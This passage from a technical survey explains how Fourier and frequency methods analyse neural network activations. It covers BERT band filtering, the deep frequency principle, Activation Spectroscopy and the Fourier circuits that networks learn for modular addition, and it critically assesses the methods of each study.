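Tamkin and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the filtered vectors to identify a word's part of speech, to classify the utterance that contains a token (for example as an apology or a hedge), and to identify which of 20 internet newsgroups a document came from. Of the three bands, the high band did best on part of speech, the mid band on utterance type, and the low band on topic. Compared with the unfiltered vectors, the high band did slightly worse on part of speech, perhaps because neighbouring words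 can help, as in a list of nouns. The mid band did about as well as the unfiltered vectors on utterance type, and the low band did much better on topic.

This last result has a simple explanation that doesn't require BERT to store topics in slow variation. The low band contains only the average over the text and half a cycle of a cosine, so filtering replaces each token's vector with roughly the document's average vector. The classifier can then predict the topic using evidence from all 512 tokens instead of one. Averaging ordinary word vectors would also make the topic easier to predict. The same caution applies to the other bands, because filtering mixes information from different positions, so a probe on a filtered vector tests what the sequence contains rather than what the token's own activations contained. Repeating the experiment on the vectors that enter BERT's first layer would show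 how much the later layers add.

Filters can also be part of the model. Tamkin and colleagues divided the 768 units of BERT's last layer into five groups and limited each group to one frequency band. They trained this model, BERT + Prism, for another 50,000 steps on BERT's usual task of predicting masked words. They gave an ordinary BERT the same extra training and probed both.

| Task | BERT | BERT + Prism |
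|---|---|---|
| Topic of document | 32.21% | 51.01% |
| Type of utterance | 47.09% | 54.02% |
| Part of speech | 95.86% | 94.41% |

The differences are far larger than the variation between three probing runs, which was at most 0.61 points. The filtered model was also better than ordinary BERT at predicting words in the middle of a block of 100 hidden tokens, where only distant context was available. Its predictions dipped at the edges of the block, while ordinary BERT's didn't. Tamkin and colleagues take the dip as a sign that the filtered model depends on distant text, some of which was hidden.

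Part of these gains comes from the filter itself, which carries information from every position to every other. This is also why an analyst can't simply add the filter to a language model that generates text from left to right. The filtered value at each token would depend on later tokens, including the one the model is supposed to predict. An analyst can still apply the filter to recorded activations, but the filtered vector at a token contains information the model didn't have when it processed that token.

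### Using frequencies to detect false statements

Large language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, usually called hallucinations. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (2025) proposes a detector that samples a model's activations across its layers while it generates an answer, applies the Fourier transform, and uses the strongest non-constant component as a feature. The paper reports an improvement of more than 10 percentage points over earlier methods on several benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

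The paper describes its signals as temporal but samples them across layers, so frequency is measured in cycles per layer rather than per token. Depth is a much less natural axis for a Fourier transform. A model with 32 layers gives only 16 frequencies above zero, and the steps between layers need not be equivalent at different depths. Activations that grow steadily with depth would also produce a strong low-frequency component, so the strongest component might reflect that growth rather than oscillation.

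Even so, the feature could be useful for detecting errors. One could test whether its usefulness depends on frequency by shuffling the layers into a random order, using that same order for every answer, and retraining the detector. This would change only the order of the activations, so if the detector worked just as well, its success wouldn't depend on oscillation through the layers.

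## Measuring the function from a hidden layer to the output

So far the activations have been the signal. An analyst can also treat them as the input variable and measure how fast the output changes as they change. This shows how complicated a function the later layers compute. If that function is simple, the earlier layers have already done much of the network's computation.

The function from a hidden layer to the output also has a frequency across inputs, but its inputs are the hidden layer's activations rather than the network's input. The spectrum of the activations doesn't measure this frequency. In the ReLU network that outputs a 50-cycle wave, for example, the function from the hidden layer to the output is a weighted sum, which doesn't oscillate.

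### Why an ordinary Fourier transform fails

Write $\mathbf{h}_i$ for the vector of activations that input $i$ produces, and $y_i$ for the correct label or the network's output. A Fourier transform for scattered points exists:

$$\hat y(\mathbf{k}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, e^{-2\pi i\, \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i}.$$

The $i$ in the exponent is the imaginary unit. Computing one coefficient takes a single pass through the data, but the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of units, just as it does with the number of pixels when the input is an image. The analyst also can't choose where to sample, because the real inputs determine where the points lie. A sample of 30,000 points can determine at most 30,000 independent coefficients.

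For their study of whole networks, Xu and colleagues used two substitutes that also work for hidden layers. One keeps a single direction. The analyst picks a unit vector $\mathbf{p}$, considers only frequencies $\mathbf{k} = k\mathbf{p}$, and gets a one-dimensional transform of the projected points:

$$\hat y_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, e^{-2\pi i\, k\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i)}.$$

The result depends heavily on the direction. Suppose two units produce the four activation pairs $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the output is $+1$ when the signs differ and $-1$ when they agree. If we project the pairs onto either unit's axis, each position has one output of $+1$ and one of $-1$, so every coefficient is zero. If we project them onto the diagonal, the outputs are $-1$, $+1$, $-1$ in order of position, which is a clear oscillation. Xu and colleagues report similar results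 for directions other than the one in which their images vary most, but the output is not guaranteed to vary along the chosen direction.

### Smoothing over data points

The other substitute covers all directions at once but separates only slow variation from fast. Ideally, the analyst would keep every frequency shorter than some cutoff and compute its share of the power. By the convolution theorem, multiplying a spectrum by a filter is the same as smoothing the original function, so the analyst can avoid the transform altogether. A Gaussian is a convenient filter because its Fourier transform is also a Gaussian. On a dataset, the smoothed value is a weighted average of the labels of nearby points:

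$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, G(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)}{\sum_j G(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)}, \qquad G(\mathbf{u}) = e^{-|\mathbf{u}|^2/(2\delta)}.$$

The low-frequency ratio is the share of the power that survives:

$$\mathrm{LFR} = \frac{\sum_i |y_i^{\text{low}}|^2}{\sum_i |y_i|^2}.$$

For a very small variance $\delta$, each point's average includes only its own label, and the ratio is 1. For a very large $\delta$, every point gets the average of all the labels. With ten equally common classes, each coded as a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, the ratio falls to 0.1. How quickly it falls between these extremes depends on how close points with different labels are to each other.

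Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, plot the slope of this ratio against $1/\delta$ and call it the ratio density function. Its peak shows roughly where the power is concentrated. $1/\delta$ behaves like a frequency squared, although they treat it as the cutoff frequency. For example, smoothing a densely sampled wave of angular frequency $\omega$ multiplies its height by $e^{-\delta\omega^2/2}$, so the ratio is $e^{-\delta\omega^2}$, and its slope peaks at $1/\delta = \omega^2/2$. Doubling the frequency therefore moves the peak to four times the value of $1/\delta$, from about 4.9 for $\sin \pi x$ to 19.7 for $\sin 2\pi x$.

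### The deep frequency principle

Xu and Zhou wanted to explain why deeper networks often need fewer training epochs. They split a network in two at a hidden layer. The earlier part turns each input into activations, and the later part has to map those activations to the correct labels. They call this mapping the effective target function. It depends on the activations and the correct labels but not on the later layers, so it describes what those layers have to learn rather than what they compute.

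The first experiment used four variants of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each variant had one convolutional part fewer than the one before, and all ended in the same two fully connected layers. The deeper variants reached a given training accuracy in fewer epochs. In these variants, the effective target function entering the fully connected layers had its power at higher frequencies before training, and that power moved towards low frequencies faster during training. Replacing the labels with the networks' own outputs gave similar results.

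They then compared the layers of a single network with five hidden layers of 500 tanh units each, trained on 30,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Initially, deeper layers had higher peak frequencies. By the end of training the order had reversed, and the peak frequency was lower in each successive hidden layer. They summarised these findings as the deep frequency principle: during training, the effective target function of a deeper hidden layer is biased towards lower frequencies. They argued that this makes the task of the later layers easier, because networks fit low frequencies first.

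As an exception, the paper also reports that fully connected networks with 20, 60 and 80 layers learned more slowly as depth increased, and that the effective target function near the output had more high-frequency power in the deeper networks. Residual connections removed most of the differences in learning speed and high-frequency power.

This exception fits the principle's explanation of speed, but it also fits a simpler explanation in which low frequency is a sign of training progress. A network that has separated the classes will have smooth labels over its activations, regardless of why it learned quickly. In the ResNet18 experiment, the deeper variants had higher accuracy at the same epoch, so one would expect their effective target functions to be smoother. Comparing the variants at equal training accuracy would help distinguish the two explanations.

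### Does the comparison between layers control for scale?

Frequency here means cycles per unit of activation, so it depends on how large the activations are. If every activation is multiplied by $c$, all squared distances grow by $c^2$, and a peak at $1/\delta$ moves to $1/(c^2\delta)$. Doubling the activations divides the peak position by four. In a ReLU network, one can double a layer's activations without changing the output for any input, by doubling the layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights. A deeper layer may therefore have a lower peak only because its activations are larger.

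Xu and Zhou controlled for scale by dividing each unit's activations by their largest absolute value, which puts them between −1 and 1 and cancels any common factor. They report similar results without this step. They also gave the hidden layers of the MNIST network equal widths because the ratio depends on the number of dimensions. They describe no control for the number of dimensions in the ResNet18 variants, where removing convolutional parts could change how many activations reach the fully connected layers.

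However, scaling by the maximum does not fully control for the size of the activations, because one extreme input can set the maximum. Suppose a layer has 500 independent units whose activations average zero. The average squared distance between two inputs' activations is about 1,000 if most activations are near −1 or 1, but about 40 if the typical activation is only 0.2 in magnitude and a few inputs reach 1. The peak would differ by a factor of 25 between these cases even if the classes were equally well separated relative to the distances within the layer. Training could produce such a difference by pushing tanh units towards their limits. Dividing each layer's activations by the typical distance between two inputs' activations would be a better control.

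Whether to remove scale depends on the question. Scale does not affect how complicated the remaining function is, but it does affect learning speed. In a linear output layer trained by gradient descent, doubling the activations makes each component of the error shrink four times as fast. An analyst who wants to explain training speed should therefore report the spectrum both with and without normalisation.

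Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, had already used a measure that avoids part of the problem. They link each input to the inputs with the most similar activations at a given layer, and weight each link $A_{ij}$ by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two activation vectors but not on their lengths. Multiplying all activations by a constant therefore changes nothing. For a signal $s$ that is 1 for inputs in one class and 0 for the rest, they compute

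$$\sigma(s) = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2,$$

up to a constant factor. This is the total weight of the links between that class and the others. Eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links play the role of waves, and a small $\sigma$ means that the class labels vary slowly over the graph. Lassance and colleagues expected $\sigma$ to fall with depth. In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the similarities formed clear blocks by class in the deep layers and less clear ones in the middle, which agrees with the general idea behind the deep frequency principle.

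They did not want $\sigma$ to fall too quickly, though, so they penalised large changes in $\sigma$ between successive layers. The network lost a little accuracy on clean images but coped better with noise. *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (2021) cites earlier work showing that $\sigma$ keeps changing after training accuracy has levelled off near 100%, so it isn't just a substitute for accuracy.

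Independent replications of the layer-by-layer result are hard to find. Xu, Zhang and Luo (2022), in *Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep learning*, cite only the original experiments for it. The smoothing method is more widely used. *Phase-shifted Adversarial Training* (2023) uses it with $\delta$ fixed at 3, so the boundary between low and high frequencies depends on the scale of the inputs. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) applies it to language models by replacing tokens with their embeddings, because distances between token numbers are meaningless.

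The coding of the labels also matters. *An output scaling layer boosts deep neural networks for multiscale ODE systems* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to predict chemical and nuclear reactions. In the chemical data, target values ranged from about −100,000 to 100,000. A nonlinear rescaling that compressed the large values moved the ratio density function towards low frequencies, and the network reached comparable accuracy in about a sixth of the epochs. This supports a link between the measure and training speed. But the paper measured the function from the network's input to the labels, so the result doesn't test the order of the hidden layers.

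### Sets of neurons instead of waves

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, start from a different concern. A network may store a feature in the joint state of several neurons, none of which is informative alone. Their method, Activation Spectroscopy, reduces each activation to on ($+1$) or off ($-1$) and treats the output as a function of the on-off pattern. Any such function of $n$ neurons has a unique expansion

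$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad \hat f(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} f(x) \prod_{i\in S} x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of neurons. This is a discrete Fourier transform with only two samples along each axis. Two samples allow just two waves, a constant and an alternation, and $S$ lists the neurons along which the function alternates.

Exclusive or, the function from the projection example, outputs $+1$ if exactly one of two neurons is on. It is the simplest function that depends only on a joint state.

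| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output $f$ | $f x_1$ | $f x_2$ | $f x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| on | off | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| off | on | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| off | off | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The averages are the four Fourier coefficients, and only the joint one is non-zero, so $f = -x_1x_2$. Knowing the state of only one neuron doesn't help predict the output. For comparison, a function that is $+1$ only if both neurons are on equals $\frac{1}{2}(-1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2)$, so each neuron also has an effect of its own.

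The size of the set takes the place of frequency. Large sets are the high frequencies because changing any one of their members reverses the sign of the product. Gaussian smoothing weakens large products more than small ones. Patterns that differ in one neuron are at squared distance 4, so their weight is $a = e^{-2/\delta}$. If all patterns occur equally often, smoothing multiplies each $x_i$ by $(1-a)/(1+a) = \tanh(1/\delta)$, and a product of $|S|$ neurons by $\tanh(1/\delta)^{|S|}$. At $\delta = 1$, a single neuron keeps 58% of its power, a pair keeps 34%, and a product of ten keeps 0.4%.

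### Searching for the large coefficients

A layer of 500 neurons has $2^{500}$ sets of neurons, so Reing and colleagues adapt the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a method from theoretical computer science that finds large coefficients without computing every coefficient.

1. Divide all the sets into those that contain the first neuron and those that don't.
2. Estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each group from random samples.
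3. Discard any group whose sum is below a threshold, since none of its members can exceed it.
4. Split the remaining groups on the next neuron, and continue until each contains a single set.

If the output is always $+1$ or $-1$, the squared coefficients add up to 1. With a threshold of 0.04, at most 25 groups can survive each step, so 500 neurons need at most 25,000 estimates, assuming the estimates are accurate.

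The algorithm assumes that all patterns are equally likely. Real inputs produce only a tiny fraction of them, and feeding random patterns to the later layers would reveal little about normal operation. Reing and colleagues therefore set the function to zero for every pattern that doesn't occur in the data. This creates spurious ties between coefficients. In one of their examples, five neurons produce only four patterns. Neurons 3 and 4 always equal the product of neurons 1 and 2, neuron 5 is always on, and the output equals that same product. Eight of the 32 coefficients are then equally large, including the one for all five neurons together, and the rest are zero.

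Activation Spectroscopy adds a filter to remove such duplicates. Before a neuron is added to a set, the filter checks whether its state matches, or nearly matches, the product of some neurons already in the set. Here, the filter would leave $\{1,2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{4\}$. These three sets remain interchangeable on the data, so the coefficients can't show which of them the later layers use. To find out, the analyst would have to change neuron 3 alone and see whether the output changes.

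### Experiments on digits and sentiment

Reing and colleagues first compared Activation Spectroscopy with eight standard methods for scoring the importance of inputs, using an artificial function of four variables with known coefficients. They defined a variable's true importance as how often flipping it changes the output, and measured error as the distance between the estimated and true distributions of importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a network trained to compute the function, Activation Spectroscopy had an error of 0, while the other methods' errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.11. When the researchers added a fifth variable that never changed, the other methods' errors rose to between 0.17 and 0.48 because they assigned importance to the constant. When they instead added 96 variables of random noise, Activation Spectroscopy had an error of 0.04 using 1,000 samples per estimate and 0.19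 using 50, while the best alternative had an error of about 0.25 in both cases. This measure of importance favours Activation Spectroscopy because it equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets containing the variable.

The MNIST experiments began with the input pixels, which are already nearly black and white. To distinguish 0 from 8, the method selected pixels in the inner bar of the 8. For 7 and 1, it selected the top bar of the 7 and pixels related to its width and angle. To distinguish each digit from all the others, it selected pixels around the digit's general outline. Two of the standard methods highlighted roughly the same pixels whether a digit was compared with one other digit or with all of them.

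Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step. With more dropout in a hidden layer of the digit classifier, the important sets became smaller and more neurons duplicated their information. This is expected, because a large set is useless if dropout removes any of its members, and copies protect against that loss.

The sentiment experiment used layer 10 of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, after fine-tuning on sentences labelled by emotion. The search returned sets of up to four neurons. The experiment then tested these sets on 6,400 sentences by setting active neurons to zero and inactive ones to their mean activation. Changing at least one of the sets altered the model's classification 32.4% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for random sets of the same size.

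There is less evidence for joint effects. Changing neurons individually gave a different result from changing them as a group in only 0.96% of cases. For one sentence about a horror podcast, changing neuron 700 alone altered the classification, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not. Reing and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the joint state matters.

### The cost of on-off patterns

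Making activations binary discards their size. An activation of 0.1 and one of 10 both count as on, even if the later layers respond to them very differently. The threshold is natural for ReLU, which outputs exactly zero when a unit is off, but less so for the smoother GELU units in RoBERTa.

Reing and colleagues acknowledge that reducing activations to on-off patterns can lose a great deal of information. They report that each pattern corresponded to just one vector of continuous activations in all their experiments, but they are unsure whether this holds for other networks. This result is weak evidence that little information is lost, because a layer with hundreds of neurons has so many possible patterns that a few thousand inputs will rarely share one. Unique patterns would be common even if the output depended entirely on the sizes of the activations.

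A more direct check is to replace each activation with one of two values, the neuron's average when on or its average when off, and run the later layers on the result. If the outputs barely change, the on-off pattern contains most of what the later layers use. If accuracy falls sharply, the Boolean coefficients describe a function that differs substantially from the one the network computes.

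## Recovering the algorithm of a network trained on modular addition

Modular addition is the task on which frequency analysis has come closest to recovering a network's whole algorithm. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output $(a+b) \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing their sum by $p$. Adding hours on a clock is the case $p = 12$, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime such as $p = 113$. With $p = 113$ there are 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to record a hidden unit's activation for every one.

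### Why the number is the natural axis

In these experiments, each number enters the network as a list of 113 values, with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, so 5 is initially no closer to 6 than to 90. The order comes from the task, because adding 1 to $a$ always moves the answer one step, and 0 follows 112. Activations for $a = 0, \dots, 112$ therefore form one full period, as the discrete Fourier transform assumes, so there is no jump at the end and no spectral leakage. The 56 frequencies above zero cover all variation with $a$.

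Sine and cosine waves suit this task because they represent addition as rotation. At frequency $k$, each increase of 1 in $a$ rotates the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ by the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, so adding two numbers means adding their angles.

The distinction between low and high frequencies means little on this axis. If we multiply every number by 14 and take remainders, all the sums stay correct, but a wave of frequency 1 in the new labels is a wave of frequency 14 in the old ones. Since all labels start out equally far apart, a network with random weights is no more likely to use one frequency than the other, so we can't predict from spectral bias which frequencies it will use.

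### The founding case

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on 30% of the input pairs for $p = 113$. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

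Nanda and colleagues first took the Fourier transform of the trained embeddings along the number axis. Only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable size, and the later layers made significant use of only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They call these five the key frequencies.

A hidden unit's activation $h(a,b)$ depends on both numbers, so its spectrum needs two frequencies:

$$H_{j,k} = \sum_{a=0}^{p-1}\sum_{b=0}^{p-1} h(a,b)\, e^{-2\pi i (ja + kb)/p}.$$

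The position of a peak shows what the unit depends on. A unit that responds only to $a$ has power only at $k = 0$. A unit that responds only to the sum $a+b$ has power only at $j = k$, and one that responds only to the difference $a-b$ has power only at $j = -k$. The product $\cos w_k a \cos w_k b$ equals half of $\cos w_k(a+b)$ plus half of $\cos w_k(a-b)$, so its power splits equally between the sum and the difference. A one-dimensional spectrum along $a$ would show a spike at the same frequency in all of these cases.

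For 433 of the 512 hidden units, the sines and cosines of a single key frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variance over all input pairs. The network's logits, the scores it gives the possible answers before turning them into probabilities, had only 20 large components. These were the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies.

From this, Nanda and colleagues reconstructed the following algorithm.

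1. The embedding converts $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines at the key frequencies.
2. The attention and hidden layers multiply these and combine the products into waves in the sum. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the two angles, the identities are
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$
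3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute
$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c.$$
4. The network adds these scores over the key frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum at $c = (a+b) \bmod p$.

The weights support the third step directly. The matrix from the hidden units to the logits has 113 rows, one per answer, so it also has a spectrum along the number axis. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce the matrix with an error under 0.55% of its size. When Nanda and colleagues projected the hidden activations onto the direction for $\cos w_{42} c$, they got mainly the product of the two cosines, with a coefficient of 64.6, and the product of the two sines, with a coefficient of −68.5. These coefficients are nearly equal and opposite, as the identity for the cosine of a sum requires. For each of the ten directions,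 a single wave in $a+b$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

The source of the products is less clear. An attention head averages the vectors for $a$ and $b$ with weights that depend on both numbers, so it can multiply a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$. Only two of the four heads did this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two varied in opposite ways and together only amplified the embeddings. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 presumably come from the ReLU units.

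### Why the network needs several frequencies

In this algorithm, a single frequency is enough to find the right answer. The correct $c$ scores $\cos 0 = 1$ and every other answer scores less. But the highest-scoring wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.9985$, only about 0.0015 less. This gap is the same for every frequency because 113 is prime, so some wrong answer is always one step away on the circle. For frequency 14, that answer is off by 8, since $14 \times 8 = 112 \equiv -1 \pmod{113}$.

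An answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990 at frequency 35. Adding the two waves therefore rules out that answer, and the highest-scoring wrong answer is now off by 16. With equal weights, the gap grows as follows.

| Frequencies | Score of correct answer | Strongest rival is off by | Gap | Gap per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 8 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 16 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
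| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 48 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 16 | 2.41 | 0.48 |

The gap matters because the network exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. To make the correct answer a thousand times as likely as the next most likely answer, the network must multiply the scores by about 4,500 if it uses one frequency, but by less than 3 if it uses all five. Large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay discourages.

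### Ablations and progress measures

Nanda and colleagues then changed parts of the network and measured its loss, the average negative log probability it gives the correct answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 hidden units with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies in the hidden units | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
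| Keep only the ten key directions of the hidden activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The strongest evidence about the hidden layer is that the network performed slightly better with only the ten directions, and worse than guessing without them. Four more networks with different random weights each used three or four key frequencies, at different values, and gave similar results.

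They turned two of the ablations into measures of progress during training. Restricted loss keeps only the constant and the key frequencies in the logits. Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs, so it rises when the network starts to rely on those frequencies even for pairs it has already memorised. These divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation**, up to epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss both fall, so the network fits the training pairs without the key frequencies.
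- **Circuit formation**, up to epoch 9,400. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly change.
- **Cleanup**, up to epoch 14,000. Weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution, and the test loss drops suddenly.

The algorithm was therefore largely in place well before test accuracy improved. An analyst can compute these measures only after training, once the key frequencies are known, though the largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies gives a similar curve.

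Restricted loss could in principle make a network that has only memorised look as if it had begun to generalise, because the filter acts on the table of logits for all pairs and so mixes values from training pairs into those for test pairs. However, restricted loss stayed high throughout memorisation, which suggests that the mixing alone had little effect here.

Nanda and colleagues also trained some networks with dropout instead of weight decay. The three trained with half their hidden units switched off at each step all exceeded 99.95% test accuracy, but their embeddings weren't concentrated on a few frequencies.

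### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single hidden state. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one with 256 tanh units on the same task and found the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) in the embeddings, hidden states and output weights. The output weights had 12 significant singular vectors, a pair for each frequency. Waves in $a+b$ fit the projections of the final hidden state onto these vectors with relative errors below 2%.

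He then removed frequencies from the output weights, first singly and then cumulatively.

| Frequency | Accuracy without this frequency | Accuracy without this and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

The last figure is chance accuracy, one in 113. Removing only one frequency at a time and measuring only accuracy could wrongly suggest that the network uses none of them. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring loss, which rises when the gap between the correct answer's score and the others shrinks, even if the correct answer still scores highest.

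In the ideal algorithm, any single frequency ranks the correct answer first, so accuracy would stay at 100% until the last frequency was removed. In the real network, accuracy falls earlier because small errors in the scores exceed the remaining gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest.

### Networks with one hidden layer

A network without attention has to use its activation function to compute products. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studies one with 512 ReLU units and $p = 23$. After training, each unit's input weights for the two numbers followed cosines of the same frequency, $\cos(w_k a + \phi)$ and $\cos(w_k b + \phi)$. Its output weights followed a cosine with twice the phase, $\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)$.

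The paper explains this doubling by replacing ReLU with a square. Squaring the unit's input gives

$$\big(\cos(w_k a+\phi) + \cos(w_k b+\phi)\big)^2 = 2\cos^2\!\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\big(1 + \cos(w_k(a+b) + 2\phi)\big).$$

The wave in $a+b$ has phase $2\phi$, so output weights with the same phase turn it into $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. They also produce two unwanted waves, whose phases contain $2\phi$ and $4\phi$. In the trained network, the phases of the units at each frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves cancelled when the network summed the units. The paper compares this to a majority vote.

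The factor $\cos^2$ doesn't cancel, because it has no $\phi$ in it. Multiplying it out leaves

$$\tfrac12\cos w_k(a+b-c) + \tfrac14\cos w_k(2a-c) + \tfrac14\cos w_k(2b-c).$$

Wrong answers at $2a$ and $2b$ therefore also get a peak, half as high as the correct answer's. The 512 units covered all 11 available frequencies, which keeps the scores of all other wrong answers small. The network can then scale up its weights until the correct answer's score is clearly the highest.

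Swapping the activation function after training tests whether the square is a fair substitute for ReLU. The trained network remained 100% accurate with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers, with the identity or the cube. The network therefore depends on the even part of ReLU, which is also the part that adds even harmonics to a centred wave.

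### How the frequencies arise in training

At the start of training, each unit's random weights contain every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that while the weights are small, the frequencies in a unit grow independently, each at a rate that depends on its current size and on how close its output phase is to twice its input phase. The frequency that comes to dominate the unit is usually one that started out comparatively strong and well aligned.

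This analysis breaks the weights into waves from the outset, so it takes for granted that waves are the right components. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive them from the training data instead. If $a$ is fixed, the answer is always $b$ shifted by $a$ places, so the table that matches each $b$ with its answer is a shift matrix. All shift matrices have the same eigenvectors, and these are the Fourier waves. Early in training, the gradient depends mainly on these tables, which lets each frequency evolve on its own:

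$$\frac{d\hat u_k}{dt} \approx C\,\hat w_k\,\overline{\hat v_k} - \lambda\,\hat u_k.$$

Here $\hat u_k$, $\hat v_k$ and $\hat w_k$ are the coefficients at frequency $k$ of one unit's weights for $a$, $b$ and the output. The bar reverses the phase, $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The equations for $\hat v_k$ and $\hat w_k$ have the same form.

If all three coefficients have the same size $x$ and aligned phases, the equation becomes $dx/dt = Cx^2 - \lambda x$, so a frequency grows only if its coefficients start above $\lambda/C$. Without weight decay, the solution is $x(t) = x_0/(1 - Cx_0t)$. If $C = 1$ and the coefficients of two frequencies start at 1.0 and 1.1, they reach 10 and 110 at time 0.9, so the ratio between them grows from 1.1 to 11. This explains why a trained unit ends up with one frequency, though the equations stop applying once the weights are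 large.

Wang and colleagues tested how weight decay affects networks trained on data with 10% random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything and had 0% test accuracy. With a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.0001$, it learned both the rule and the random labels. With 0.0005 it learned the rule and ignored the random labels, and with 0.001 it failed to learn. Most units shrank towards zero, and those that grew had most of their power at one frequency.

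In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) studied the directions in which a transformer's attention weights were changing most. He moved the weights slightly along each direction, measured how much the hidden state changed for every input pair, averaged the changes over pairs with the same sum modulo 97, and took the Fourier transform of the averages. For addition, a single frequency dominated the transform.

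For multiplication, Xu found a single frequency only after he ordered the numbers as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so multiplication becomes addition of positions in this list. A transform in ordinary numerical order would hide the pattern. For $a^2+b^2$, no simple order produced a dominant frequency. Xu notes that his account doesn't predict which frequencies a network will use or how many.

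### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two transformers with $p = 59$ that had nearly the same kind of embedding spectrum but computed the sum in different ways. In both, the leading components of the embeddings were almost pure waves that placed the numbers on circles. One transformer had ordinary attention, while the other gave every token the same fixed attention, which could only add the embeddings together.

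Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described the clock, because it adds the angles of the two numbers. The other network used what they call the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

$$\cos\!\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8, on the opposite side. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 12. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to find the line, and like a pizza slice with its mirror image, both sides count. An absolute value removes the difference between the sides, and ReLU units can compute one easily. Since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, it also doubles the half angle. The resulting scores are

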